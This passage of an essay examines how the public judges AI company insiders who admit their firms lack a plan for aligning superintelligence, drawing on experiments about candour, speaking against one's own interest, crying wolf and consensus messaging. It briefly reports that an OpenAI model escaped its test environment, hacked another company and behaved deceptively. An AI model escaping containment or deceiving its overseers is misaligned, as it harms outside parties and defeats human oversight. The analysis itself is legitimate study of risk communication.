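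In the first study, 271 people recruited online guessed how many of 100 published findings had held up when other researchers repeated them. The average guess was 61. In the second, 269 people were told the number was 39, 61 or 83, depending on their group. (In the real project, between a third and a half held up.) Trust in psychologists as a community averaged 4.63, 4.94 and 5.26, respectively, on a seven-point scale. The gap between the lowest and highest groups was about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49), and it was almost the same when Wingen and colleagues repeated the comparison.

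That headline figure compares bad news with very good news. Since people expected about 61, the group told 61 better represents the public before it hears any news. Compared with that group, the bad news lowered trust by 0.22 standard deviations. With about 90 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

Wingen and colleagues then tried to repair the damage in three ways:

- They told some participants that psychology had since become much more open, with public data and plans registered in advance. Trust averaged 4.80, against 4.66 for those who heard only the bad news.
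- They explained the cause. Blaming hidden differences between experiments left trust unchanged, at 4.80 against 4.76. Blaming bad research practices took it down to 4.45, although that drop could be chance.
- They named bad practices as the cause, described the reforms and added an invented follow-up project in which 83 of 100 recent findings had held up. Trust averaged 4.54, against 4.35 for those who heard only the bad news.

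None of the repairs produced a statistically clear gain. Wingen and colleagues say their samples were too small to rule out modest benefits, and they used very short texts. A later German experiment with 390 people used a stronger treatment, adding several minutes on psychology's reforms to a video about its failures. People who saw the longer video trusted researchers slightly more than those who saw only the failures (5.2 against 5.0). But they trusted psychology's past findings less (3.7 against 4.4), presumably because they had learned how much had needed fixing.

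Altenmüller and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which trust in psychology fell after people read about proposed reforms. One suggested explanation is that readers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that the reforms were not already standard. An AI company could easily provoke the same reaction. Many people probably assume that a company whose model breaks into another firm's computers has to report it somewhere. When Ball said that OpenAI had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents, the lack of a policy may have shocked people more than any incident, and a promise to write one would draw attention to its absence.

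### Does the speaker gain what the institution loses?

Together, these studies suggest that admitting a failing helps the person who admits it and hurts the institution they are talking about. The evidence for the harm to the institution is stronger than the evidence for the benefit to the speaker. The table converts the published averages into standard deviations. For the experiments on speakers, the comparison is with a scientist who didn't raise the matter.

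| Experiment | What people judged | Effect of the admission or bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Altenmüller and colleagues, doubts about own findings | The researcher's integrity and benevolence | +0.29 (may be chance) |
| Same | The researcher's expertise | +0.05 (may be chance) |
| Koetke and colleagues, limits of the results | The scientist's trustworthiness | +0.31 (may be chance) |
| Same | Belief in the research | −0.49 |
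| Koetke and colleagues, limits of the methods | The scientist's trustworthiness | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Same | Belief in the research | −0.36 |
| Wingen, 39 findings held up, against 61 | Trust in psychologists as a community | −0.22 (may be chance) |
| Wingen, 39 findings held up, against 83 | Trust in psychologists as a community | −0.49 |

The estimates for speakers are all positive, but none is large enough to be sure of. The only clear losses are to the research or the field. It is safer to say that speakers lose nothing by admitting a failing than that they gain from it.

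Believing a study is different from trusting an institution, and only Wingen and colleagues measured institutional trust. Their texts had no speaker, so participants were reacting to news about psychology and could not reward anyone for being candid. No experiment here asked the same participants to rate both a person who admits a failing and the organisation that person works for.

There is also some evidence that goodwill toward a speaker extends to the institution. In an experiment with 1,843 people, scientists who talked about their failures came across as warmer and more open, and this raised support for science, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned sharing failures boosts perceptions of scientists*. But failed experiments are a normal part of research, and people probably don't hold them against science. *Facets of Trust in Science*, a survey of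 564 Austrians by Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues, similarly found that people can regard researchers as ethical and competent even when their results are inconsistent. A company's failure to control its own product is harder to excuse.

### Apologies, denials and getting in first

Whether an admission helps may also depend on the kind of failing. Earlier studies disagreed about whether accused people do better to apologise or deny. In some, victims thought better of wrongdoers who apologised, while in others, participants were more willing to vote for a politician accused of sexual or financial misconduct if he denied it. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argued that both results could be right, because people judge lapses of competence differently from lapses of integrity.

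They reasoned that one success is good evidence of competence, because an incompetent person could hardly have managed it, while one failure is poor evidence of incompetence, because able people have bad days. The reverse holds for integrity. One honest act proves little, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but one dishonest act proves a lot, because people assume that someone with integrity would never have done it. An apology always confirms guilt, but it also signals that the person will do better. That signal outweighs the admission of guilt after a lapse of competence, but not after a lapse of integrity.

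Two experiments supported the argument. Participants judged a stranger facing an unproven allegation. Apologising restored more trust than denial when the allegation concerned competence, while denial restored more when it concerned integrity. But when evidence of guilt emerged later, people trusted those who had apologised more than those who had denied the allegation.

Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested declining to comment in a follow-up, *Silence Speaks Volumes*. They found it a poor answer to either kind of accusation, because it neither disputes the guilt nor offers any prospect of improvement. In Altenmüller and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, silence did not harm Kugler, probably because nobody had accused him.

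Fuoli et al., in *Denial outperforms apology*, note that crisis communication specialists have generally treated apology as the best way to restore a company's image. They contrast this with the trust experiments, where people accused of deliberately abusing trust for personal gain lose less trust by denying it than by apologizing.

The timing of an admission matters as well as its wording. Lawyers use a tactic called stealing thunder, in which they disclose damaging facts about their own side before the opponent can. In 1993 Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested it on mock jurors, who gave damaging evidence less weight when they heard it first from the side it hurt. Disclosing early makes the speaker look honest, and the news no longer seems like something they wanted to hide.

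Research on scientists fits this loosely. Mede et al. describe an experiment in which people trusted a study's authors less after someone else failed to replicate it. In Altenmüller's experiment, psychologists who raised doubts themselves did not lose trust. The two experiments used different texts, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Of the September 2026 statements, Pachocki's comes closest to stealing thunder. He published his essay before Coxon resigned, although OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in and the July letter had come earlier. Hubinger spoke after Coxon's accusations had spread. He could confirm them, dispute them or stay quiet, but he no longer had the advantage of speaking first.

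### Hubinger's statement, part by part

Hubinger accepted criticism when he replied "Jacob is correct here". Methner, Bruckmüller and Steffens (2020), in *Can accepting criticism be an effective impression management strategy for public figures?*, tested this response with fictitious politicians. Participants saw politicians who openly accepted criticism as warmer and more moral than those who rejected it, and trusted them more. That should help Hubinger personally. But the comparison is again with people who rejected criticism, and the politicians were responding to criticism of themselves, while Hubinger was agreeing with criticism of his employer.

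He then defended Anthropic's benevolence by saying it was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In Kim and colleagues' terms, this is a failing of competence, the less damaging kind, which people forgive when someone admits it.

But the two remarks interact. People forgive a poor performance partly because the person may not have been trying, and Hubinger ruled that excuse out. If Anthropic is doing its best and still has no plan, more effort will not produce one, and either the company isn't good enough or the problem is extremely hard. Listeners who believe the problem is extremely hard need not think any worse of Anthropic, particularly if they have read Pachocki's statement that no lab has solved alignment, but they might well think worse of the whole industry for building the technology anyway.

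The reasoning about bad days doesn't fully apply to unpreparedness either. Kim and colleagues wrote about single incidents, which observers can attribute to circumstances. Having no plan is an ongoing condition, and listeners have no earlier success to weigh against it.

Hubinger's reply also doesn't commit to doing anything differently, and such commitments worked best in Altenmüller and colleagues' experiments. "Trying its best" describes what Anthropic already does. Kim and colleagues' definition of an apology requires both responsibility and regret, and Hubinger expressed neither on the company's behalf. Pachocki offered something closer to a reform when he asked for mandatory safety bars, although that depends on governments as well as on OpenAI.

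If the effects in the table carried over, listeners would rate Hubinger's integrity the same as before or up to about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and their confidence in Anthropic's control of its technology would fall by perhaps 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. The second range is less certain because psychology studies and social media breaks are very different from extinction.

The public's response also depends a lot on whether listeners think Hubinger is speaking for Anthropic or for himself. He wrote "we", and he runs the work he calls unfinished. If listeners take him to be speaking for Anthropic, the company gets some of the credit for candour and he shares the blame for the missing plan. If they think he is an employee speaking out against the company, he gets the credit and Anthropic looks exposed. Anthropic's answer to Coxon, that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the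 industry, encourages the second reading, because the company appears to be reassuring the public while its own researcher does the opposite.

That answer wasn't quite the boast that Altenmüller's participants punished, since a company can have stronger safeguards than its rivals and still not have enough. But people who had just read "we do not yet have a plan" could easily take it as a refusal to admit weakness, the one response that reliably reduced trust in these experiments.

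### Knowing the danger and carrying on

Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone, and he works for Anthropic, which is building more powerful AI. Anyone who hears him has to decide whether the failing is one of competence or integrity. If Anthropic can't yet do something difficult, its failing is one of competence. If it knows the danger and goes ahead regardless, many people would call that a failing of integrity however frank its staff are, and integrity is what Coxon's accusation was about.

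The closest experimental match is the group in Altenmüller and colleagues' first study who read that Romberg doubted his old work but would adopt none of the reforms. They trusted him much less than the group who read that he had the same doubts and promised some reforms, rating his integrity and benevolence at 3.83 out of 6, compared with 4.95. The gap was larger for the credibility of his future research, which they rated at 2.92, compared with 4.18.

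Altenmüller and colleagues found no sign that refusing to change looks especially bad after self-criticism, though they had thought it might because it would seem inconsistent. Participants rated Romberg 3.44 when he refused reforms and denied any weakness, somewhat below the 3.83 he got when he refused reforms but admitted the weakness. By that measure, an insider who admits the danger and carries on does better than one who denies it and carries on, but much worse than one who admits it and changes course. However, the stakes in the study were tiny, since nobody comes to harm when a psychologist declines to share his data, and the inconsistency might bother people more if the subject were human extinction.

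*Ignorance can be trustworthy* argues that people decide whom to trust largely by judging intent, and that a person who seems to know how others see their behaviour appears to be acting more deliberately. This raises trust when the behaviour is helpful and lowers it when the behaviour is harmful. The theory is about knowing what other people think, not knowing that a technology is dangerous. Still, an insider who has publicly described the danger can hardly claim to have overlooked it, and listeners may conclude that the company is taking the risk on purpose.

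Insiders can argue that less careful developers would build the technology anyway, so it is safer for careful people to be at the front. Listeners who accept this will see a company in a bad situation and go back to judging its competence. The argument is unlikely to move those who already see a moral failing, if Kim and colleagues are right that people expect someone with integrity to hold back whatever the incentives. Denial worked best for integrity failings in their experiments, but the companies cannot deny building models that they announce themselves. They can only dispute whether building them is wrong.

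Kim and colleagues' experiments don't settle which way most people would go, because their participants judged an allegation about something already done, while the harm Hubinger described lies in the future. Some listeners may not see a lapse yet, only a warning from someone well placed to give one. His honesty makes it harder to dispute what the company knew, so his statement could raise his reputation for integrity and lower Anthropic's. Hubinger probably gets less credit than someone who had resigned would, because he is still helping to build the technology.

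## Who is speaking and what they stand to gain

Hubinger is paid by Anthropic, the company whose missing plan he described. Some people will see that as a reason to believe him, since employees usually have an interest in saying that all is well. Others think AI companies profit from seeming dangerous, so they will see an Anthropic researcher who talks about extinction as helping his employer. The two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same job because they disagree about what he stands to gain.

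### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed that a criminal could be very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, but persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker enforcement, which would have suited him. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8* cites the experiment to explain why people trust speakers who argue against their own interest.

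*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes in detail a 1978 experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested the reasoning behind this. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Participants might learn that he had past ties to industry or to environmentalists. They might also learn that his audience was the company's own workers, or environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

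The lawyer's speech was more persuasive when it went against what people expected him to say. The experimenters distinguished two kinds of bias that listeners look for. A speaker has a knowledge bias if his background has distorted his view of the facts, and a reporting bias if he has some reason not to say what he thinks. When the lawyer had an environmentalist past, participants thought he was sincere but had a biased view of the issue. When he defended the river in front of environmentalists, they thought he was insincere. In both cases they found the speech less convincing than when he had industrial ties or was addressing the company's workers.

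Wood explains this with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If listeners see an obvious motive for a statement, they think it less likely that the speaker made it because it was true. If the only obvious motives were against making the statement, they conclude that the facts must have been strong enough to overcome those motives.

An AI insider could have either bias. Hubinger's job gives him a reason to reassure the public, so people who suspect reporting bias should be more inclined to believe him when he doesn't. Knowledge bias is harder to dismiss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a typical Anthropic employee as someone who watches AI improve all day, then spends nights and weekends with similar enthusiasts discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. A listener might accept that Hubinger and Coxon are sincere and still think that people who live like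 that lose their sense of proportion. Sincerity wasn't enough to make the lawyer with the environmentalist past persuasive, and it may not be enough for an insider either.

Wood's follow-up gave less clear results. She had 288 women students read an interview in which another student, Jim H., gave an opinion on restricting pornography on campus that was always the opposite of the reader's own. Some of the students had already read his views on free speech. They thought him less biased and more objective when his opinion on pornography clashed with those views, for example when a supporter of free speech wanted restrictions. It is unclear whether they also found him more persuasive. In the results section of her thesis, Wood reports that the predictable Jim was more persuasive, but in the discussion she says the surprising one was, so one of these statements must be a mistake. Neither was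 reliably more persuasive than a Jim whose views on free speech were unknown. An earlier study by Koeske and Crano, which Wood cites, likewise found that a predictable speaker lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one people had no expectations about. A surprising speaker probably has a clear advantage over a predictable one, but perhaps not much over one whose views are unknown.

Students who found Jim's position surprising given his background also remembered fewer of his arguments than students who knew nothing about it. Wood's explanation is that people who have decided a speaker is unbiased can accept his conclusion without studying his reasons. Readers who did this with Hubinger's post could miss details that are important to its meaning, such as the low risk he sees from current models. However, Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite for topics that affected participants'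 own futures, such as the job market for graduates, and AI is probably one of those topics.

### Warnings as advertising

These results apply to insiders only if listeners think insiders would prefer to keep quiet, and many people do not assume that. Axios writes that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to move faster, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

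People who see the warnings as marketing can point to two motives. A company that says its product might end humanity is also telling investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A large company may also gain from calling for regulation, because it can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. Many people seem to suspect the second motive. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% thought the motives were mixed, and a third felt they didn't know enough to say.

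Fewer people dismiss the warnings themselves. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of existential risk were a marketing stunt. The two polls asked different questions three months apart, so the gap between 43% and 26% may not mean much. But people can consistently believe that a company's fear is real and that the bill it favours is self-serving.

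The marketing explanation also fits some statements better than others. "This could destroy humanity" contains a boast about the technology's power, but "we do not yet have a plan" mostly describes a defect, which would hardly attract a bank choosing an AI supplier. Having no policy for reporting serious incidents, as Ball said of OpenAI, would not attract customers either. People who suspect hype therefore have more reason to discount Hubinger's figure of more than 10% than his remark about the plan, but they may not treat the two differently, since both appeared in the same post.

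The companies' behaviour in September is also some evidence against the marketing explanation. Anthropic answered Coxon by advertising its safeguards, which would be odd if alarm was good for business. According to Axios, the labs were "in full panic" about public dislike of AI even before the latest warnings, and most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop the technology. This doesn't rule out a marketing motive in earlier years, when warnings carried less political risk.

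### How suspicion weakens the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much the disagreement about motives should matter. The key is how much more often someone would make the statement if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies' safeguards are inadequate. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) She believes that insiders would say "we have no plan" 40% of the time if the safeguards were inadequate, and only 5% of the time if they were adequate, because few people would run down their own employer for no reason. After hearing the statement, she should put the chance that safeguards are inadequate at:

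(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.20 ÷ 0.225 = 89%

A second listener also starts at 50% and agrees with the 40%. But he suspects hype, and thinks insiders would say the same thing 30% of the time even if the safeguards were fine. His belief should rise only to:

(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.20 ÷ 0.35 = 57%

The trusting listener thinks the speaker is eight times as likely to make the statement if it is true as if it is false, while the suspicious listener thinks the speaker is only 1.33 times as likely. The safeguards are the same in both calculations.

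Where the listeners start matters as well:

| Belief that safeguards are inadequate, before the statement | After it, for the trusting listener (5%) | After it, for the suspicious listener (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 25% |
| 50% | 89% | 57% |
| 80% | 97% | 84% |

The admission has the largest effect on trusting people who had assumed things were under control. People who already believed the safeguards were poor have little room to change their views, and suspicious people don't change theirs much, whatever they believed before.

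Suspicion of a speaker's motives shouldn't by itself make anyone more confident in the safeguards. Hearing insiders say "we have no plan" should reassure only listeners who think insiders are more likely to say it when the safeguards are adequate than when they aren't, which is a strange thing to think. Someone who feels safer after a warning is therefore probably reacting to the speaker, or to a sense of being pushed, rather than weighing the evidence.

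Most people are neither fully trusting nor fully suspicious. A listener who thinks there is a one in four chance that insiders are hyping would take a weighted average of the two figures (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% = 11.25%), and her belief would rise from 50% to 78%. Modest suspicion weakens the effect of an insider's admission but leaves most of it intact.

Insiders' silence is also evidence about whether safeguards are adequate. If the trusting listener expects insiders to speak up 40% of the time when safeguards are inadequate, and they say nothing, her belief that safeguards are inadequate should drop from 50% to 39%. The suspicious listener's belief should drop only to 46%.

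Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separate a source's expertise (how closely people think its reports track what turns out to be true) from its bias (the gap people expect between its reports and the truth). When a report is a number, a listener who knows the size of the bias can correct for it. Someone who thinks AI researchers exaggerate threefold can take "more than 10%" to mean about 3%. This correction doesn't work for "we have no plan", which people can only believe or doubt.

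### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the research firm Engagious, is the best recent evidence on whether insiders' warnings persuade. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The groups were small and the firm reports no participant count or scores, so the results are best treated as informed impressions.

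The July script told listeners to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the full story of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment, hacked another company and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering.

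The comparison has problems even for a focus group. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as dropping a weak argument that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction, and any of these changes could have helped. It also asked different people at different times and didn't test the executives and the incident together. Still, the result fits the Bayesian example, because a break-in with a named victim is much harder to dismiss as salesmanship than an executive's opinion.

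It's also unclear whether doubt about the executives reduced support for safeguards. In the July round, participants backed all six policies Engagious tested, including mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The executives' warnings did not make conservatives more afraid, but conservatives liked the policies anyway.

The incident may have made September's statements more credible than July's, because Coxon and Hubinger's audience had by then had the chance to hear about a model doing something its makers didn't intend. That is a guess, though, since nobody compared how people who knew about the break-in and people who didn't responded to the same statements.

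### Does the messenger matter at all?

One large experiment suggests that people react to what they hear about AI but hardly at all to who says it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one, or nothing. The positive text said, for example, that AI can make buildings more energy-efficient, and the negative one that AI uses as much energy as whole nations. Each text named a scientist as its source for half its readers and a news outlet for the other half.

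The content of the text had a large effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 30 points when it came from the news and by 28 when it came from a scientist. It also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, from an average of 42 in the control group. The messenger had a detectable effect on only one of the many outcomes measured, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. Brodeur and colleagues point to an earlier study of home heating in which the choice among four messengers made no difference.

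This is useful evidence that a short text about AI can shift support for regulation slightly. It is weaker evidence about insiders, because the news outlet in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both sources were passing on the same research and neither had anything to gain or lose by it. A test of speaking against interest would need a source with a known stake, such as the company whose data centres use the electricity. Readers can also look up a figure for energy use, but they have to take an insider's word that nobody has a plan.

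### Trust in AI companies and AI scientists

Most people do not start out trusting the institutions that AI insiders come from. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted in late 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Publishing this result went somewhat against Anthropic's interest as an AI company, so it had little reason to invent it. More recent research by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

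People who don't trust a company to make decisions may still believe its staff when they admit a problem. Low trust in the companies probably makes reassurances less effective without weakening admissions much. But it also means that many listeners already suspect the safeguards are poor, so they learn less from an admission.

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares American adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists, and scientists in general. A national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025 rated each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The panel rated AI scientists lowest overall. The difference came from one part of the prudence score, the belief that the scientists' work is causing unintended consequences.

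An admission of unpreparedness comes close to saying that unintended consequences are likely, so it fits that belief and people should find it easy to accept. It won't improve their view of AI scientists' prudence, but the panel doubted the scientists' caution more than their honesty, which suggests that people may be willing to hear bad news from them. Politics also predicted attitudes to AI scientists much less well than attitudes to climate scientists, so an AI researcher's warning may not yet sound like one party's message. Judging by the Engagious groups, this may not extend to famous executives.

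### Five kinds of messenger

The table lists what a listener might weigh when hearing the same admission from five speakers. The entries are inferences from the experiments above, not findings.

| Speaker | What they might gain | What they might lose | What they can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Investment, customers, rules that suit a large company | Sales and public goodwill, if the alarm sticks | Nearly everything at their own company |
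| Employee who stays | A name for candour; their shares if the company thrives | Their job, or standing with colleagues | Their own team's work in detail |
| Employee who resigns | Attention, a new career | Salary, shares they have not yet earned | What they saw before leaving |
| Academic | Attention, research funding | Reputation, if proved wrong | Published work, but not unreleased models |
| Government official | Powers and budget for their agency | Blame for not having acted sooner | What companies disclose or let them test |

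**Chief executives** have the most knowledge and the most suspicious motives. In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. A majority didn't, and several brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it, but many still took the warning seriously. Respondents also took seriously an unnamed AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Their main reaction was fear, and 48% expressed either fear or firm opposition. People can believe an executive's warning without trusting him to manage the danger, which is close to ideal for someone hoping to build support for outside safeguards.

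Musk is an awkward test case because people have such strong feelings about him. Slingshot Strategies found that opinions of Grok, his company's chatbot, had less to do with the product than with what people already thought of him. People have no such opinions of an insider they've never heard of, such as Hubinger before September.

**The employee who resigns** has the strongest claim to be speaking against their own interest. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, and in the Bayesian example a sacrifice like that lowers the chance that he would say such things if they were false. Slingshot Strategies also has some evidence that the public thinks better of a company that makes a sacrifice. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War had blacklisted it. Respondents across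 party lines praised the refusal, and some thought better of the company because of the blacklisting. But they heard about it from an interviewer whose question described Anthropic quite favourably.

Listeners may still doubt the expertise or motives of someone who resigns. Axios calls Coxon a "low-level" employee, and he had not been at Anthropic long. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, and 142 million views are a kind of reward. Amodei and others had been giving Axios similar warnings for years without a comparable reaction. Coxon's resignation may explain the difference, but his posts were also angrier and came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

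**The employee who stays** faces what Axios calls the obvious response: "Then why are you racing to build it?" But Hubinger was more senior than Coxon, ran the work in question, and was contradicting his employer's public line while still depending on the company for his pay. The two statements together are probably stronger than either alone. A wish for attention on Coxon's part wouldn't explain why Hubinger, who hadn't left, agreed with him, and Hubinger's interest in protecting his shares wouldn't explain Coxon's statement. Still, the two worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments, so a listener shouldn't give the second statement as much weight as the first.

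**Academics** start with more trust. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, along with international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. Among the 15% who knew least about what AI can currently do, however, company executives and engineers were trusted as much as university researchers. Academics also lack the labs' early access to models. According to Axios, the labs work with models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on later models months ahead. A professor can credibly say that the field has no solution, but the public needs somebody from Anthropic to say credibly that Anthropic has no plan.

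**Officials** get little trust in general, but somewhat more when the alternative is a company. When Verasight asked who could better determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. The conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation", so they might hear an agency's alarm as a bid for more power. A politician known for opposing regulation would be a better messenger for them. Axios reports that Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" after Coxon's posts and said guardrails were needed. His position resembles that of the lawyer with industrial ties who defended the river. Nobody seems to have tested whether his remark changed any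 minds.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of this directly shows what effect an insider's admission has. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomised exposure to a real insider's statement, and the closest studies each lack something essential.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before and after the talk, attendees answered questions about the size of the existential risk from AI, their confidence, and how high a priority reducing the risk should be. The survey can show whether their views changed, but not whether the speaker's identity contributed, because everyone attended the same event. People who attend a talk on extinction are also more likely than most to consider the speaker's arguments fairly.

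*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by contrast, looks at the whole public over time. It considers warnings by authority figures since the launch of ChatGPT, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of several AI companies signed. The paper finds little strong evidence that these warnings raised public interest in regulating AI, and argues that talk of catastrophe is a poor way to mobilise people. It came out ten months before Coxon resigned, and the 2023 statement contained no admission of unpreparedness. Still, its findings are a good reason not to assume that insiders' statements influence the public just because newspapers print them.

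A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could take one sentence, such as "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and randomly attribute it to a chief executive, a serving employee, one who has just resigned, a professor or an official. A control group would read something unrelated. Researchers would need to ask separately what people thought the speaker had to gain, because the theory predicts that this perception is what changes. Telling half of each group about the Hugging Face break-in first would also be useful. The groups would have to be large, because the messenger made little difference to Brodeur and colleagues' participants.

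### Crying wolf

Insiders also have to consider what happens if they warn and nothing goes wrong. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 people, including AI researchers, legal experts and local policymakers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. They were more reluctant if they would be the only person warning, or if the risk was speculative and lacked objective evidence. The team suggests letting experts warn anonymously.

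Both conditions fit Coxon's position fairly well, although the open letter in July had already spread the responsibility across more than a thousand people. By the time Hubinger replied, he was no longer the only one speaking. This may partly explain why admissions come in clusters.

If insiders fear blame, the public should also take less comfort from their silence. Suppose this fear halves both figures in the trusting listener's calculation, so that insiders say "we have no plan" 20% of the time when the safeguards are inadequate and 2.5% when they are adequate. An admission would be as strong evidence as before, because the ratio is still eight to one. But silence would lower her belief that the safeguards are inadequate from 50% to only 45%, instead of 39%.

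Caviola and colleagues studied people deciding whether to warn, so their results can't show whether the public turns on those who raise false alarms. Tornado warnings offer better evidence, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm rate. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took shelter. Residents had little idea what the rate was and generally thought the warnings more accurate than they were.

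The two studies measured different things. In a survey, people may misremember or overstate what they did, whereas deaths are hard to miscount, so I lean towards thinking that false alarms do some harm.

 

Unlike the warnings in both cases, a warning that AI might kill everyone can't be checked at a set time unless the speaker gives a date. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and everyone can then see whether it was right. Hubinger did give a timeframe, the next decade. If the 2030s pass without a catastrophe, people may hold the warning against him, even though that wouldn't make his 10% estimate wrong. "We do not yet have a plan" isn't a prediction, so a decade without a catastrophe can't refute it. A company that says it in 2026 and again in 2028 hasn't raised a false alarm, but listeners who have seen no harm in those two years may stop treating it as news.

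## Expert agreement, disagreement and backfire

Someone who reads Hubinger's post learns that one well-placed researcher thinks Anthropic has no plan, but not how many of his colleagues would say the same. People who can't check a technical claim often go by how many experts accept it, so an admission from a whole field might have more effect than one from a single employee. Most research on this concerns climate change. Psychologists tell people what share of scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, then ask those people what they believe and what they want governments to do.

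### The gateway belief model

The leading account of how these consensus messages work is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested in a national experiment. It describes a chain:

1. People underestimate how many scientists agree, and a message giving the true share raises their estimate.
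2. The higher estimate makes them more inclined to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and makes them worry more.
3. Greater belief and worry make them more supportive of public action.

In this model, a consensus message can affect policy support only by changing people's estimate of expert agreement, which then changes their belief and worry. The estimate is called the "gateway" for this reason. People infer the belief from the estimate by a rule of thumb, "consensus implies correctness", a phrase quoted in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, which studies how misinformation affects the same chain.

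*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. On average, a single message about expert agreement raised people's estimate of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the fact itself by 0.12. Both figures may be a little high, because the averages in the preregistered experiments were 0.36 and 0.08.

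The meta-analysis didn't cover policy support. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) measured it in 10,527 people on six continents. About a third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another third read a control message. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | 43 experiments, three topics | 27 countries, climate change |
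|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of scientists who agree | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the fact | 0.12 | 0.06 (it is happening), 0.10 (humans cause it) |
| Worry | Not covered | 0.05 (moderate evidence of an effect) |
| Support for public action | Not covered | 0.02 (weak evidence of no effect) |

The effect shrinks at each step. On a policy question that splits people evenly, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations would move fewer than one person in a hundred from opposing to supporting.

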